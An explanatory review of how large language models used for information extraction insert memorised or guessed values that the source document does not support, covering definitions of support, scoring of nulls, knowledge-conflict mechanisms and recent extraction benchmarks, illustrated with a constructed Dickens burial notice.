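# Information extraction with large language models: how knowledge that is not in the text enters the output

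## What makes an extracted value supported by the text?

Information extraction turns a document into structured data, such as names, dates, relations between people and places, or the fields of a table. An archive might use it to index thousands of burial notices, and materials scientists use it to build databases from research papers. It used to require a program built for one kind of text and one kind of fact. Increasingly, people use a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue a text. It needs only an instruction and the document.

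Training stores facts in a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A model trained on many biographies of a famous person can produce the person's birthplace with no document in the prompt. When the model extracts information from a document, it can also put this memorised knowledge in a field that should hold only what the document contains. Or it may fill the field with a value that merely looks right. Recognising either error requires a definition of support, and researchers do not agree on one.

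### Two burial notices and the tasks

Here are two constructed notices. The particulars about Dickens are real; Josiah Pelling is an invention.

> Buried this day, Tuesday, 14 June 1870: Charles Dickens, novelist, who died on Thursday last.

> Buried this day, Tuesday, 14 June 1870: Josiah Pelling, schoolmaster, who died on Thursday last.

Named entity recognition finds names, and often dates, in a text and gives each a type, such as person for "Charles Dickens" and date for "14 June 1870". Relation extraction identifies how they are connected, for instance that this date is when Dickens was buried, not when he died. *Structured information extraction from complex scientific text with fine-tuned large language models* (Dunn, Dagdelen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from chemistry, in which the system must link a compound in a sentence to its use in batteries.

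Entity linking matches a name to an entry in a knowledge base such as Wikidata, a public database of people, places and things. Dickens can be linked to his entry, but the right answer for Pelling is NIL because he has none. Linking requires outside knowledge, since the notice alone isn't enough to identify which Charles Dickens it concerns. This becomes a problem only if facts from the matching entry are then added to fields meant for information from the notice.

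Most practical work with language models involves filling in a schema, a list of fields that each have a data type and a plain description. Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI*, explain the method for factory records. In one of their examples, a maintenance report mentions that a motor overheated but gives no cause. The model should enter the cause as unknown, even if a failed cooling system is likely. A null is an explicit answer of this kind, indicating that the source text gives no value for the field.

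With five fields, the correct records for the two notices look like this:

| Field | Dickens | Pelling | Basis in the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Charles Dickens | Josiah Pelling | stated |
| Occupation | novelist | schoolmaster | stated |
| Date of burial | 14 June 1870 | 14 June 1870 | stated |
| Date of death | 9 June 1870 | 9 June 1870 | inferred from "Thursday last" |
| Birthplace | null | null | absent |

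A value is supported if the source text states it or if it follows from the text under the rules of the task. For example, neither notice contains the date of death "9 June", but the Thursday before Tuesday the 14th was the 9th, so the value is supported if the task allows calendar arithmetic. If the task requires the source's wording, the value should be "Thursday last" instead.

Whether a value is supported also depends on the field it fills. If an extractor enters 14 June as the date of death, the value is unsupported even though that date appears in the notice, because the notice does not give it as the date of death. A check that only searches for the string would accept it. *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (2026) audits extracted facts with a separate category, "distorted", for material that is present in the source but whose meaning changed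 during extraction.

Suppose the extractor returns "Portsmouth" as Dickens's birthplace. This is correct and appears in many biographies, but it is not in the notice. This is leakage, which means that memorised knowledge has entered an output that should rest on the source text alone. Suppose the same extractor returns "London" for Pelling. No biography of Pelling exists for a model to have learned from, so "London" is a guessed value, which is of the right type but not based on any memorised fact about him. Both leaked and guessed values can be right or wrong.

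Even a supported value may not have come from the text. Dickens's date of death is as well documented as his birthplace, so a model could produce "9 June 1870" without using the words "Thursday last". The value would still be supported, because support is a relation between the value and the text, regardless of how the model produced the value.

### Marking words and generating them

Older extractors label each word of the source text as part of a person's name, part of a place name, or neither, and output spans selected from the text. Such a system can select the wrong words or label them wrongly, but it cannot return "Portsmouth" from a notice that doesn't contain the word. A language model generates its answer piece by piece and can draw on its whole vocabulary at each step, so it can return words that are not in the text.

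*Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (Zhan, Wang and Huang, 2026) illustrates an extraction error with a sentence about the football club Inter, which will be without a suspended French defender. The error adds the organisation "Milan". The addition is sensible because Inter plays in Milan, but the word is not in the sentence.

Zhan and colleagues, however, found no invented mentions among the mistakes of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on a standard set of news sentences. They had trained the model to copy each sentence and put brackets around the names. So a model that generates text can add words that are not in the source, but it does not always do so. This task keeps the model close to the sentence, though, and the result may not hold for a schema with an empty birthplace field, which the model could fill from memory. Even with copying, outside knowledge still affected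 the output. The most common mistake was a wrong type, such as labelling "Permian" a place when the dataset's guidelines called for "miscellaneous", and Zhan and colleagues attributed this to what the model had learned before.

A span marker also records where each value appears in the text. Generators are poor at giving these positions. When Zhan and colleagues asked eight models for the character positions of each name, the average F1 (a score explained below) on simple, non-overlapping names was 53.9, compared with 91.9 when the models marked the names with brackets.

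A model's freedom to write new words is useful. Dunn and colleagues trained a model to repair chemical formulas that stray spaces had broken up, and they point out that a system that only labels words cannot return what a reader would reasonably infer. Such a system could not turn "Thursday last" into "9 June 1870". But the ability that produces this date also produces "Portsmouth", so simply forbidding words that the source lacks would not solve the problem.

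### True but unsupported

Truth and support are separate questions, and the Dickens notice can supply an example for every combination.

| | Supported by the notice | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | 9 June 1870 as date of death | "Portsmouth" as birthplace |
| **False** | 8 June 1870 as date of death, had the printer set "Wednesday last" by mistake | "London" as birthplace |

An extractor that returns the misprinted date, 8 June, has worked correctly, because the printer made the error. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, applied the same standard to question answering in 2000. Its assessors accepted an answer that the document supported, even if the document was wrong.

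"Portsmouth" is harder to catch than "London" because it is correct. A reader who knows Dickens's life will notice that "London" is wrong but accept "Portsmouth". The only way to discover that "Portsmouth" is missing from the notice is to check, and people seldom check a value they already believe.

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem while labelling machine-written summaries for *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*. A news article mentions that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket. In the summary, he won the Masters Tournament six times. The article supports this only for readers who already know that the winner receives a green jacket, because it never explains that. They call a sentence "Out-Dependent" if the document does not entail it alone but does when combined with outside knowledge. The definition also covers "Portsmouth", although that value,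 unlike the golf summary, does not interpret anything in its source.

Machine checkers have the same weakness. When Ding and colleagues had language models classify the sentences, the models mostly labelled the Out-Dependent ones faithful, perhaps because they used memorised knowledge without detecting that they had.

People extract data from a source to learn what that source contains, so a birthplace that isn't in the notice can mislead them even if it is correct. A historian counting how many newspapers mentioned Dickens's origins would wrongly include this notice and cite it for information it doesn't contain. The added birthplace does little harm if the user only wants a table of facts about Dickens.

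Values that come from the model's memory also weaken independent confirmation. Suppose the historian extracts Dickens's birthplace from the burial notice, an obituary and a later biography, and gets "Portsmouth" each time. If the model supplied the notice's "Portsmouth" from memory, that value probably goes back to biographies much like the one already on the list, so the historian has at most two independent sources, not the three there appear to be. The number of sources matters in practice. According to Dang, Kelly and Lin (2007), in *Overview of the TREC 2007 Question Answering Track*, assessors choosing between contradictory answers could consider how many distinct sources supported each. If the biographies had been wrong, extraction would have repeated their mistake for every document about Dickens, and the results would have seemed to confirm one another.

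### Scoring the example

Three figures dominate reports on extraction. Precision is the share of returned values that are correct. The recall score is the share of the values in the answer key that the system found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall score / (precision + recall score)

The key for the Dickens notice has four values because the birthplace is null. The last column of the table shows what happens if someone compiles the key from a biography and adds "Portsmouth" as a fifth value.

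| Output | Precision | Recall score | F1 | F1 with "Portsmouth" in the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four supported values, null for birthplace | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| The same four and "Portsmouth" | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Name, occupation and burial date only | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

With the biographical key, the extractor that leaks gets a perfect score and the one that kept to the notice loses a tenth. Even with the proper key, the leaking extractor has a slightly higher F1 than the one that missed an inference but returned nothing false or from outside the notice. Judging support therefore requires looking at precision separately.

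Precision alone is also not enough to judge an extractor, because one that answers null to everything never returns an unsupported value but is useless. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) reports a similar result for ChatGPT-5-mini, whose high faithfulness scores under instructions not to make things up coincided with failures to extract facts that were in the text.

Correct nulls add nothing to the score in these formulas, so they need to be counted separately, as TREC did. In 2007, 16 of its 360 factual questions had no answer in the document collection, and the right response was "NIL", TREC's term for a null. In the results Dang and colleagues list, the best system answered 70.6% of all the questions correctly but identified none of the 16. Another system identified half of them, but only about 5% of its "NIL" responses were correct.

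### Where definitions part

Whether "Portsmouth" counts as an error depends on the scoring rule. TREC's *Question Answering Collections* defines an "unsupported" response as one that contains a correct answer but comes with a document that does not let a reader recognise it as correct. From 2000 TREC published a strict score that counted such responses as wrong and a lenient one that counted them as right. Automatic scoring by text patterns could not tell supported answers from unsupported ones, since a pattern checks only the answer. Lin (2005) regards the demand for a supporting document as part of TREC's definition, not as intrinsic to question answering. That is reasonable, because a person who asks where Dickens came from wants the fact, and any good source will do. Extraction, however, is meant to report what one particular source says, and the lenient rule does not test that.

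The word "hallucination" has made matters worse. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how it once meant output not grounded in the input and later widened to include anything factually wrong. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose reserving it for answers that are incorrect and show no sign of uncertainty. By that definition, "Portsmouth" is not a hallucination if the answer key lists the true birthplace. They audited papers from five conferences and found that only 35% define the term roughly this way.

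By contrast, Noonan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models*, build knowledge bases from documents and class any "facts that are only true based on external knowledge" as hallucinated in their grading instructions. *Faithful and Complete LLM-Assisted Automated Construction of Hierarchical Hardware Knowledge Graphs* (2026) is stricter because it requires the passage cited for a value to support it, so a correct value with the wrong citation fails.

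The choice of criterion changes results. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had people and language models judge the same 900 answers to general-knowledge questions. The people labeled the answers for factual correctness. Models instructed to check for support from the reference answer tended to reject true additions. For most combinations of judge and answering model, instructions to check factual correctness brought the verdicts closer to the human ones. In extraction the mismatch would be reversed, because a judge looking for factual errors would accept "Portsmouth" even though the text doesn't support it. Valjakka and colleagues note that support is often the proper target when a task supplies its own evidence.

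Evaluations that agree a value must be supported by the text still differ on how much inference they allow. The grading instructions in *Averaging Bias* (2026) require the source to support a claim directly or trivially entail it, and they count doubtful cases as unsupported. Those in *FaithLens* (2025) require only that the document strongly imply the statement. Pelling's date of death should pass under both. If the education field for a schoolmaster were filled in as "literate", that value might pass only under the looser rule. Some researchers therefore grade implied facts separately from stated ones.

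## How does memorised knowledge compete with the text in front of the model?

A language model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, producing each token in a single calculation that uses both the prompt and the weights, where its memorised knowledge is stored. Suppose the Dickens notice had printed the full date of death incorrectly, as 8 June. An extractor would then have two candidates for the day, "8" from the notice and "9" from the biographies in its training data. A contradiction like this between the source text and the model's memorised knowledge is called a knowledge conflict.

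The calculation gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(token | prompt and output so far) = e^(score of that token) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens

The prompt contains the instruction, the schema and the document, so the document is only one influence on the scores. If "8" scores two points higher than "9", it is about 7.4 times (e²) as likely. Anything in the network that adds three points to "9" would put it ahead. An extractor that always takes the most likely token would then return 9 June, and the record would not show that the notice's own date was a close second. An instruction to use only the document also acts on these scores, so it can make values from the text more likely but does not block others.

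### Recalling a fact and copying a value

The models discussed here are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, and the total after the last layer determines the score of each possible next token. Researchers can therefore split a score into each component's contribution, as Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) explain in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*.

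A text can trigger recall simply by containing a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) traced this process in Google's family of small Gemma 2 models, using basketball players, films, cities and songs. Early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token. Later heads extract the attribute that the prompt asks for and move it to the position where the model is about to write. In the burial notice, "Charles" and "Dickens" would combine at "Dickens", and a later head could draw "Portsmouth" from there when the output reaches the birthplace field.

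The words around a name can also help a model recall a fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95–98% of the facts when shown the passage that preceded them, but without extended reasoning they failed to recall 25–33% when asked directly. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a fact counted as stored if the model supplied it once with the passage, but as known only if the model answered all four questions about it. Still, a document that resembles a biography from the training data may bring out a fact that a direct question does not.

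A model can copy a value from the prompt because an attention head finds the relevant earlier token and passes it on to the output. Extraction depends on this ability. With it, the model can put "schoolmaster" in Pelling's occupation field although it has never encountered him before.

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-2, a small model from 2019, would recall a memorised fact or copy a false one from the prompt. Each prompt stated a falsehood, such as that Google developed the iPhone, and then began the same sentence again. In 96% of these prompts, GPT-2 gave the false answer a higher score than the true one. In the early layers, the true answer was most visible at the subject, "iPhone", and the false one at "Google". Attention then carried both to the last position, where the false answer began to outscore the true one after the fifth of twelve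 layers. Attention heads that favoured the memorised answer did so mainly by lowering the score of "Google" rather than by raising that of "Apple".

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced most of these results. In the larger Pythia 6.9B, however, the words expressing the relation influenced the true answer more than the subject did. The false answer's score also fell markedly when they replaced the repeated sentence with a question. Part of what looks like reading in the original experiment is therefore the model completing a repeated sentence. An extraction schema does not repeat the document's sentences, so copying may be harder in extraction.

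The late separation seems to be general. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) converted the internal state of models from four families into word scores after every layer. The two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. This method shows when an answer becomes readable, but the answer may be determined earlier.

### The capital of Poland is London

Much of this research goes back to a 2023 experiment by Yu and colleagues. They told a model that "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked it for the capital of Poland. The answer "London" follows the prompt, while "Warsaw" comes from memorised knowledge. The team created 62,992 prompts by pairing 248 countries and territories with one another's capitals.

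The experiments used GPT-2 and Pythia, a series of models whose training text is public, so the researchers could count how often each name occurred in it. The more often a country appeared, the more often the model gave its real capital. Models were also more likely to accept a false capital from the prompt if its name was rare, such as Palikir, than if it was common, such as Beijing. As models got larger, they gave more memorised answers, first for the most frequently mentioned countries and then for rarer ones. But the largest Pythia model tested had only 2.8 billion weights, and every prompt had the same wording and concerned a capital.

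Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment on 31 models with up to 32 billion weights. Besides GPT-2 and Pythia, they used two newer families, Qwen3 and Ministral-3. They built 47,299 prompts about capitals and added five relations from ParaConflict, a dataset of contradictions. The correlations below are between the models' ranking by size and their ranking by share of memorised answers.

| Relation | Prompts | Average share of memorised answers | Correlation with model size |
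|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 47,299 | 30% | +0.48 |
| Sport of an athlete | 532 | 22% | +0.80 |
| Author of a book | 500 | 18% | +0.81 |
| Headquarters of a company | 500 | 7% | +0.77 |
| Founder of a company | 203 | 7% | +0.81 |
| Official language | 193 | 58% | +0.43 |
| All relations pooled | | 24% | +0.53 |

The size effect thus survived, although it varied widely between families. Interpreting it requires a control, because a model that never learned who wrote a book has no memorised answer to compete with the false author in the prompt. Such a model will appear to follow the text, whatever it would do in a real conflict. Fouilhé and colleagues therefore also tested each model without the false statement. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion weights recalled none of the book authors, so the absence of memorised answers when the prompt named a false author is not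 evidence that these models read faithfully.

Capitals and official languages are a fairer test, since models with at least 1.4 billion weights recalled 85% or more of them. These two relations also have the weakest correlations with model size. This suggests much of the effect in other relations arises because larger models know more facts, not because they override the text more readily. Extraction has the same problem, so a perfect record for Pelling shows little about how the model would treat a notice for Dickens.

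The frequency effect was less consistent across models. The training text of the newer models is not public, so Fouilhé and colleagues estimated how common each country is from general word frequencies. Memorised answers clearly increased with frequency in 17 of the 31 models. In Pythia-12B, they rose from 10.9% for the rarest tenth of countries to 74.5% for the most common tenth. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B showed no such trend. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare facts firmly, or that general word frequencies may not match those in these models' training text. Qwen3-14B may also show no trend simply because it gave the memorised capital at most 2.4% of the time in any frequency group, so there was little room for variation.

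Developers usually follow the initial training with post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. Averaged over the six relations, post-training lowered the share of memorised answers by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and by 5.0 in the Reasoning version of Ministral-3, but raised it by 20.9 in the Instruct version of Ministral-3. The difference was largest for book authors in the models with eight billion weights, where the share fell by 59.8 points in Qwen3 and rose by 61.6 in Ministral-3 Instruct. To treat all models alike, Fouilhé and colleagues gave them plain text without the chat formatting that post-trained models normally receive, and allowed only ten tokens for an answer. The figures may therefore not describe these models in ordinary use.

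### Wording and surrounding text

Changing the wording of the question had an even larger effect. With the original question, Qwen3-14B never chose the memorised capital. When the prompt instead continued "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the model chose the memorised capital in 95.0% of 2,000 prompts. This 95-point swing is the largest among the 31 models. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 80 points, which appears to come from a narrower test on the Pythia models. Either figure is larger than most differences between models, so a ranking based on one wording is a poor guide to how a model will behave with another. A field description in a schema is also a form of wording, though Fouilhé and colleagues did not test schemas.

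Models are more likely to answer from the text when it elaborates on a claim than when it states the claim in one sentence. Replacing the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the same claim raised the share of answers from the prompt in all 31 models. The median gain was 19 percentage points, and gains ranged from 1 to 57. In the larger Pythia models, unrelated text of about the same length had a comparable effect. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted a paragraph about plant cells between the statement and the question, Pythia-2.8B followed the prompt 93% of the time, up from 29%. Unrelated text had inconsistent effects in the other model families, including a fall of 38.8 points in one Ministral-3 model, so added length alone cannot account for the gain in all 31 models.

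A model can also follow the prompt without understanding it. Fouilhé and colleagues reworded some statements so that the capital was *not* London, or whichever city the prompt named. The smallest Pythia model still chose that city over the real capital 97% of the time, compared with 96% before the change. Pythia-12B's rate fell from 51% to 9%. An extractor that copied like the smallest model could give "London" as someone's birthplace from a sentence that denies they were born there.

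### Larger models and explicit instructions

Extraction often uses large commercial models. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five models on 450 facts, most of them about films, books and other creative works. When a sentence in the prompt contradicted the fact, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. A subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, made almost no difference except for Llama 4 Maverick, which followed the sentence for 94.7% of the least-viewed subjects and 72.0% of the most-viewed.

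The results changed when the model had already given its answer earlier in the conversation. Claude then accepted the contradicting sentence for 95.3% of the least popular subjects but only 71.7% of the most popular. GPT-5.5 showed almost the same drop. This could matter when someone chats with a model about Dickens and then, in the same conversation, asks it to extract data from a notice about him.

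Instructions had the strongest effect. All five models followed the false sentence essentially every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, with the same sentence present, GPT-5.5 followed it 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6% and DeepSeek V3 70.8%. Extraction prompts usually resemble the first instruction, so these models should normally extract a clearly stated value, even when it contradicts a well-known fact.

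Jeripity Venkata also uses document coherence to explain why two older experiments gave different results. In one, researchers swapped names in existing passages, and models kept the memorised answer about 47% of the time. In the other, models followed fluently written counter-evidence about 96% of the time. A swapped name can clash with the rest of its passage, which may make models less likely to accept it. Jeripity Venkata did not vary coherence directly, but the gain that Fouilhé and colleagues measured from a fluent passage supports the explanation.

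None of these experiments involved extraction from long documents. A contradicting sentence placed next to a single question is easy to find and clearly relevant. In a forty-page probate file, an extractor has to find the right sentence, decide which of several people it concerns and fill many fields in one output. A model that follows the contradicting sentence 99% of the time in the simpler task may do worse on such a file.

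### Attention heads that switch roles

If a particular part of the network supplied memorised answers, switching it off might make the model extract answers only from the text. Yu and colleagues found a promising candidate among the 384 attention heads of Pythia-1.4B, a head that consistently favoured the memorised capital city over the one in the prompt. When they multiplied its output by −0.7, the share of answers that followed the prompt rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share of memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%.

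The same adjustment failed on facts from other fields, where it made both kinds of answer rarer. The head mostly promoted geographical words, so it seems to have been specific to places. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) nevertheless described separate "memory heads" and "context heads" in the later layers, and steered models by removing one kind or the other. It also notes that the heads might have other functions.

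Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, showed that the division between heads that carry memorised knowledge and heads that carry information from the prompt depends on the document. They created ParaConflict, which contains each contradiction both as a single sentence and as a coherent passage, and switched off individual heads in the small model Gemma-2B. They identified the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer in single-sentence conflicts. When the contradiction was a passage, removing either of two of these heads lowered that probability. Removing one of the two raised it by 0.13 for single sentences and lowered it by 0.17 for passages. What a head does depends on what it receives from earlier layers, and the same head can carry both memorised knowledge and information from the prompt.

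When a coherent passage contradicted the model's memorised answer, removing the three most effective attention heads raised that answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.24, but removing ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues got better results by selecting heads that acted in the same direction in every type of conflict, then running the model twice and using the first run to guide the second.

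There is other evidence against a simple switch between memorised knowledge and the text. Dotsinski and colleagues found much less specialisation among the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-2 or Pythia. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) confirmed that strengthening or weakening certain heads shifts the balance between recalled and copied answers, but also noted that earlier studies disagree about which components do what.

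### When the text gives no value

When the text contradicts memorised knowledge, it at least supplies a candidate answer. The Dickens notice doesn't give his birthplace, so the model has nothing to copy, and "Portsmouth" competes only with other plausible places and with the null. The finding that large models almost always follow a contradicting sentence therefore doesn't show that they will leave a field empty when the text gives no value for it.

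A null also corresponds to no particular words in the notice. An attention head compares a query with a "key" at each earlier token, and missing information has no key. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) propose in *AbsenceBench* that this is why models overlook omissions. They gave 14 models an original document and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The best models of early 2025 had an average F1 score of about 70%. Three models that they also tested on finding inserted lines did far better at that task. Putting a marker in each gap raised scores on the omission task by 35.7% on average, which fits the explanation because a marker provides a key. By analogy, models should return a null more easily when a burial notice includes "birthplace unknown" than when it doesn't mention a birthplace.

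*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) applies the same explanation to models that check clinical notes. A checker can quote a fabricated statement but has no text to cite for an omission. An automated search for a better checking prompt produced one that listed the items to look for, so the model could check whether each item was present instead of searching for whatever was missing. In extraction, the schema already lists what to look for, such as a birthplace, but the model must still conclude from the whole document that no passage gives one.

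Whether the model then returns a null may depend on whether it recognises the name. Ferrando and colleagues looked for features (recurring patterns in a model's internal activity) that distinguish known from unknown names. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features in the middle layers were active almost exclusively for one group or the other, across all four types of entity tested.

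These features also affected the output. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature in the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model, it refused to answer almost every question. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about a non-existent basketball player whom it had previously declined to discuss. The features act partly through attention. Later heads that extract facts attend more to a known name, and strengthening the "unknown" feature reduces that attention even when the name is familiar.

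Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to an "I can't answer" response are active by default. When a prompt contains a familiar name such as Michael Jordan, other features suppress them and the model answers. The unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin" left the default features active, and the model declined to name his sport. The account is incomplete, because the researchers got satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried and often had to change features very strongly to affect the output. Both groups also studied questions asked without a document, so it remains untested whether the same features control nulls in extraction.

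If they do, Dickens's name would suppress the null and bring up "Portsmouth", while Pelling's would leave the null in place. Recognition can also occur without the relevant fact. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. The features for a known name were weakly active, and when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The same could happen in a set of burial notices with a minor novelist whose name the model recognises but whose birthplace it never learned. The name could be familiar enough to suppress the null, and the model would then fill the field with a guess.

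## How often do models return values the document does not support?

To measure how often a model invents values, one would take the fields that the document leaves blank and calculate the share that the model fills in. Few tests of extraction report this rate. Most combine invented, misread and missing values in a single score, so readers have to infer how often models invent values from the scoring rules, from precision, or from tasks in which a computer can recognise an invented value.

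### Scoring a blank field

Two benchmarks from 2026 share the name ExtractBench, but different companies built them from different documents. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) describes the one that Contextual AI released in February. It has 35 PDF documents with answers prepared by people, and models must reply in JSON, a text format that pairs each field name with a value.

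Besides values and nulls, Ferguson and colleagues recognise a third state, missing, in which the field's name does not appear in the output. They class an error as an omission when the answer key has a value and the field is missing, and as a hallucination when the key has null and the model returns a value. By this rule, "Portsmouth" in the Dickens record is a hallucination even though it is true.

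The results give the share of outputs that were valid JSON matching the schema and the share of fields that passed, but not how many errors of each kind the models made. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced valid output in 107 of 210 attempts. None produced valid output for a 369-field schema for company financial reports. Because every field in an invalid output counts as failed, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed only 6.9% of fields.

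That figure is weak evidence of how often models invent values. Of the 103 failed attempts, 31 failed because of a stray comma and another 20 because Claude's interface rejected ten long documents for both Claude models. Within the valid outputs, 72.9% of fields passed, but a field that failed could have been misread, omitted or invented.

The company LlamaIndex released the other benchmark in July, with 370 documents and 4,869 pages. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) explains how each combination of answer and output affects the score. A missing field counts as a null.

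| Answer key | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Same value | Correct |
| Value | Different value | Lowers precision and recall score |
| Value | Null or missing | Lowers precision and recall score |
| Null | Null or missing | Correct |
| Null | Value | Lowers precision and recall score |

These rules give credit for a correct null, which the usual formulas ignore. Under them, an extractor that gets the four supported values for Dickens right but adds "Portsmouth" as the birthplace has four of five fields correct, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80. An extractor that leaves the birthplace null but misses the date of death also scores 0.80. The first extractor loses the slight advantage it had under the usual formulas, but the scores don't distinguish adding an unsupported value from missing a supported one.

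Zhang and colleagues tested 14 systems available on 1 July 2026. Codex and Claude Code are coding agents, which can write and run small programs while they work on a document. The last column of the table, calculated from the others, leaves out documents for which a system returned nothing, since those score zero.

| System | Average F1 | Documents with output, of 370 | Average F1 on those documents |
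|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 95.6% | 370 | 95.6% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 93.6% | 370 | 93.6% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 87.3% | 353 | 91.5% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 336 | 95.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.8% | 327 | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 74.9% | 366 | 75.7% |

LlamaExtract is LlamaIndex's own product, so its first place needs independent confirmation. Much of the gap between the other systems comes from documents they failed to process, often because the schema was too large. Those documents may also have been harder, which would make the results in the last column look better than they should.

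Zhang and colleagues give no separate rate for invented values. Codex with GPT-5.5 had an average precision of 95.3%, so errors of every kind, including invented values, made up 4.7% of the fields counted towards precision. The rate of invented values among fields that should be blank could be much higher, because there are fewer of them. If one field in ten were meant to be blank, 4.7% of all fields would be nearly half of the blank ones.

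On documents of more than 50 pages, omission was the larger problem. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a precision of 83.7% but a recall of only 26.5%, mainly because it stopped before the end of long lists. Zhang and colleagues instead associate invented values with dense forms, which have many blanks among similar dates, amounts and identifiers.

One of their examples is a payment statement from Medi-Cal, California's public health insurance programme. Each claim has a status, such as "APPROVES", but the status field for the individual service below it is blank. An extractor from the company Datalab copied the claim's status into the blank field, and GPT-5.4 Nano filled it with a heading from elsewhere on the page. The document supports neither value for that field, but neither required memorised knowledge. Some of what benchmarks count as invention is therefore text from the document put in the wrong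 field.

### Schemas that leave no room for absence

A schema can lead a model to return unsupported values. A required field must appear in the output, though its value can be null if the schema allows that. If the schema requires a birthplace and accepts only text, the model has no proper way to report that the document doesn't mention one. It might write "unknown", unless the schema limits the field to a fixed list of options that doesn't include it.

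The effect is strongest when software enforces the schema while the model writes. This method, constrained decoding, blocks every token that would break the schema and rescales the probabilities of the rest:

P(token with the schema enforced) = P(token) / sum of P over all permitted tokens

Suppose a schema for burial notices requires a marital status and allows only "single", "married" and "widowed", but Pelling's notice doesn't give one. Suppose also that each option is one token, and that the model gives null a probability of 0.90, "married" 0.06, "widowed" 0.03 and "single" 0.01. Blocking null raises the other three to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. An extractor that takes the most likely option then returns "married", and the record doesn't show that null was originally fifteen times as likely.

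Ferguson and colleagues repeated all 210 attempts with the providers' schema enforcement switched on. Valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%, partly because the providers' software rejected some schemas outright. GPT-5 still produced output for the loan agreements, but the share of fields that passed fell from 86.9% to 70.0%. In discussing their results, Ferguson and colleagues point to the rigidity of constrained decoding, which forces a model to write every mandatory field. A model that has only read the schema in its prompt can skip a difficult field or return null.

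*SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a test from Apple, found a smaller loss when models filled schemas from screenshots, photographs, charts and documents. On about 1,200 examples, all six GPT and Gemini models got fewer fields right when the schema was enforced than when it was given in the prompt, by 1.7 to 5.1 percentage points.

Forced answers could explain part of these losses, but so could other effects of enforcement. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that keeping to a complex format may leave a model less capacity for processing the document. Neither team isolated the effect of allowing null, which would require running the same documents through two schemas that differ only in whether they permit null, then counting the values returned for fields the documents leave blank.

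The wording of a prompt can also make a model more likely to fill a field. Ferguson and colleagues told models to "extract all the required information" and did not mention null. Zhang and colleagues told models to use null for anything absent from the document, but also warned them not to return an empty list when the page contained rows. This difference in prompts is another reason not to read the higher scores in the July benchmark as progress since February.

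### Small models and hydropower licences

Well before these benchmarks, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Model Is Not a Good Few-shot Information Extractor* that ChatGPT and other models of the time, given a few examples of each task, often returned a label where the right answer was "None". They attributed this partly to hallucination and partly to mistakes about where a name or phrase begins and ends. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

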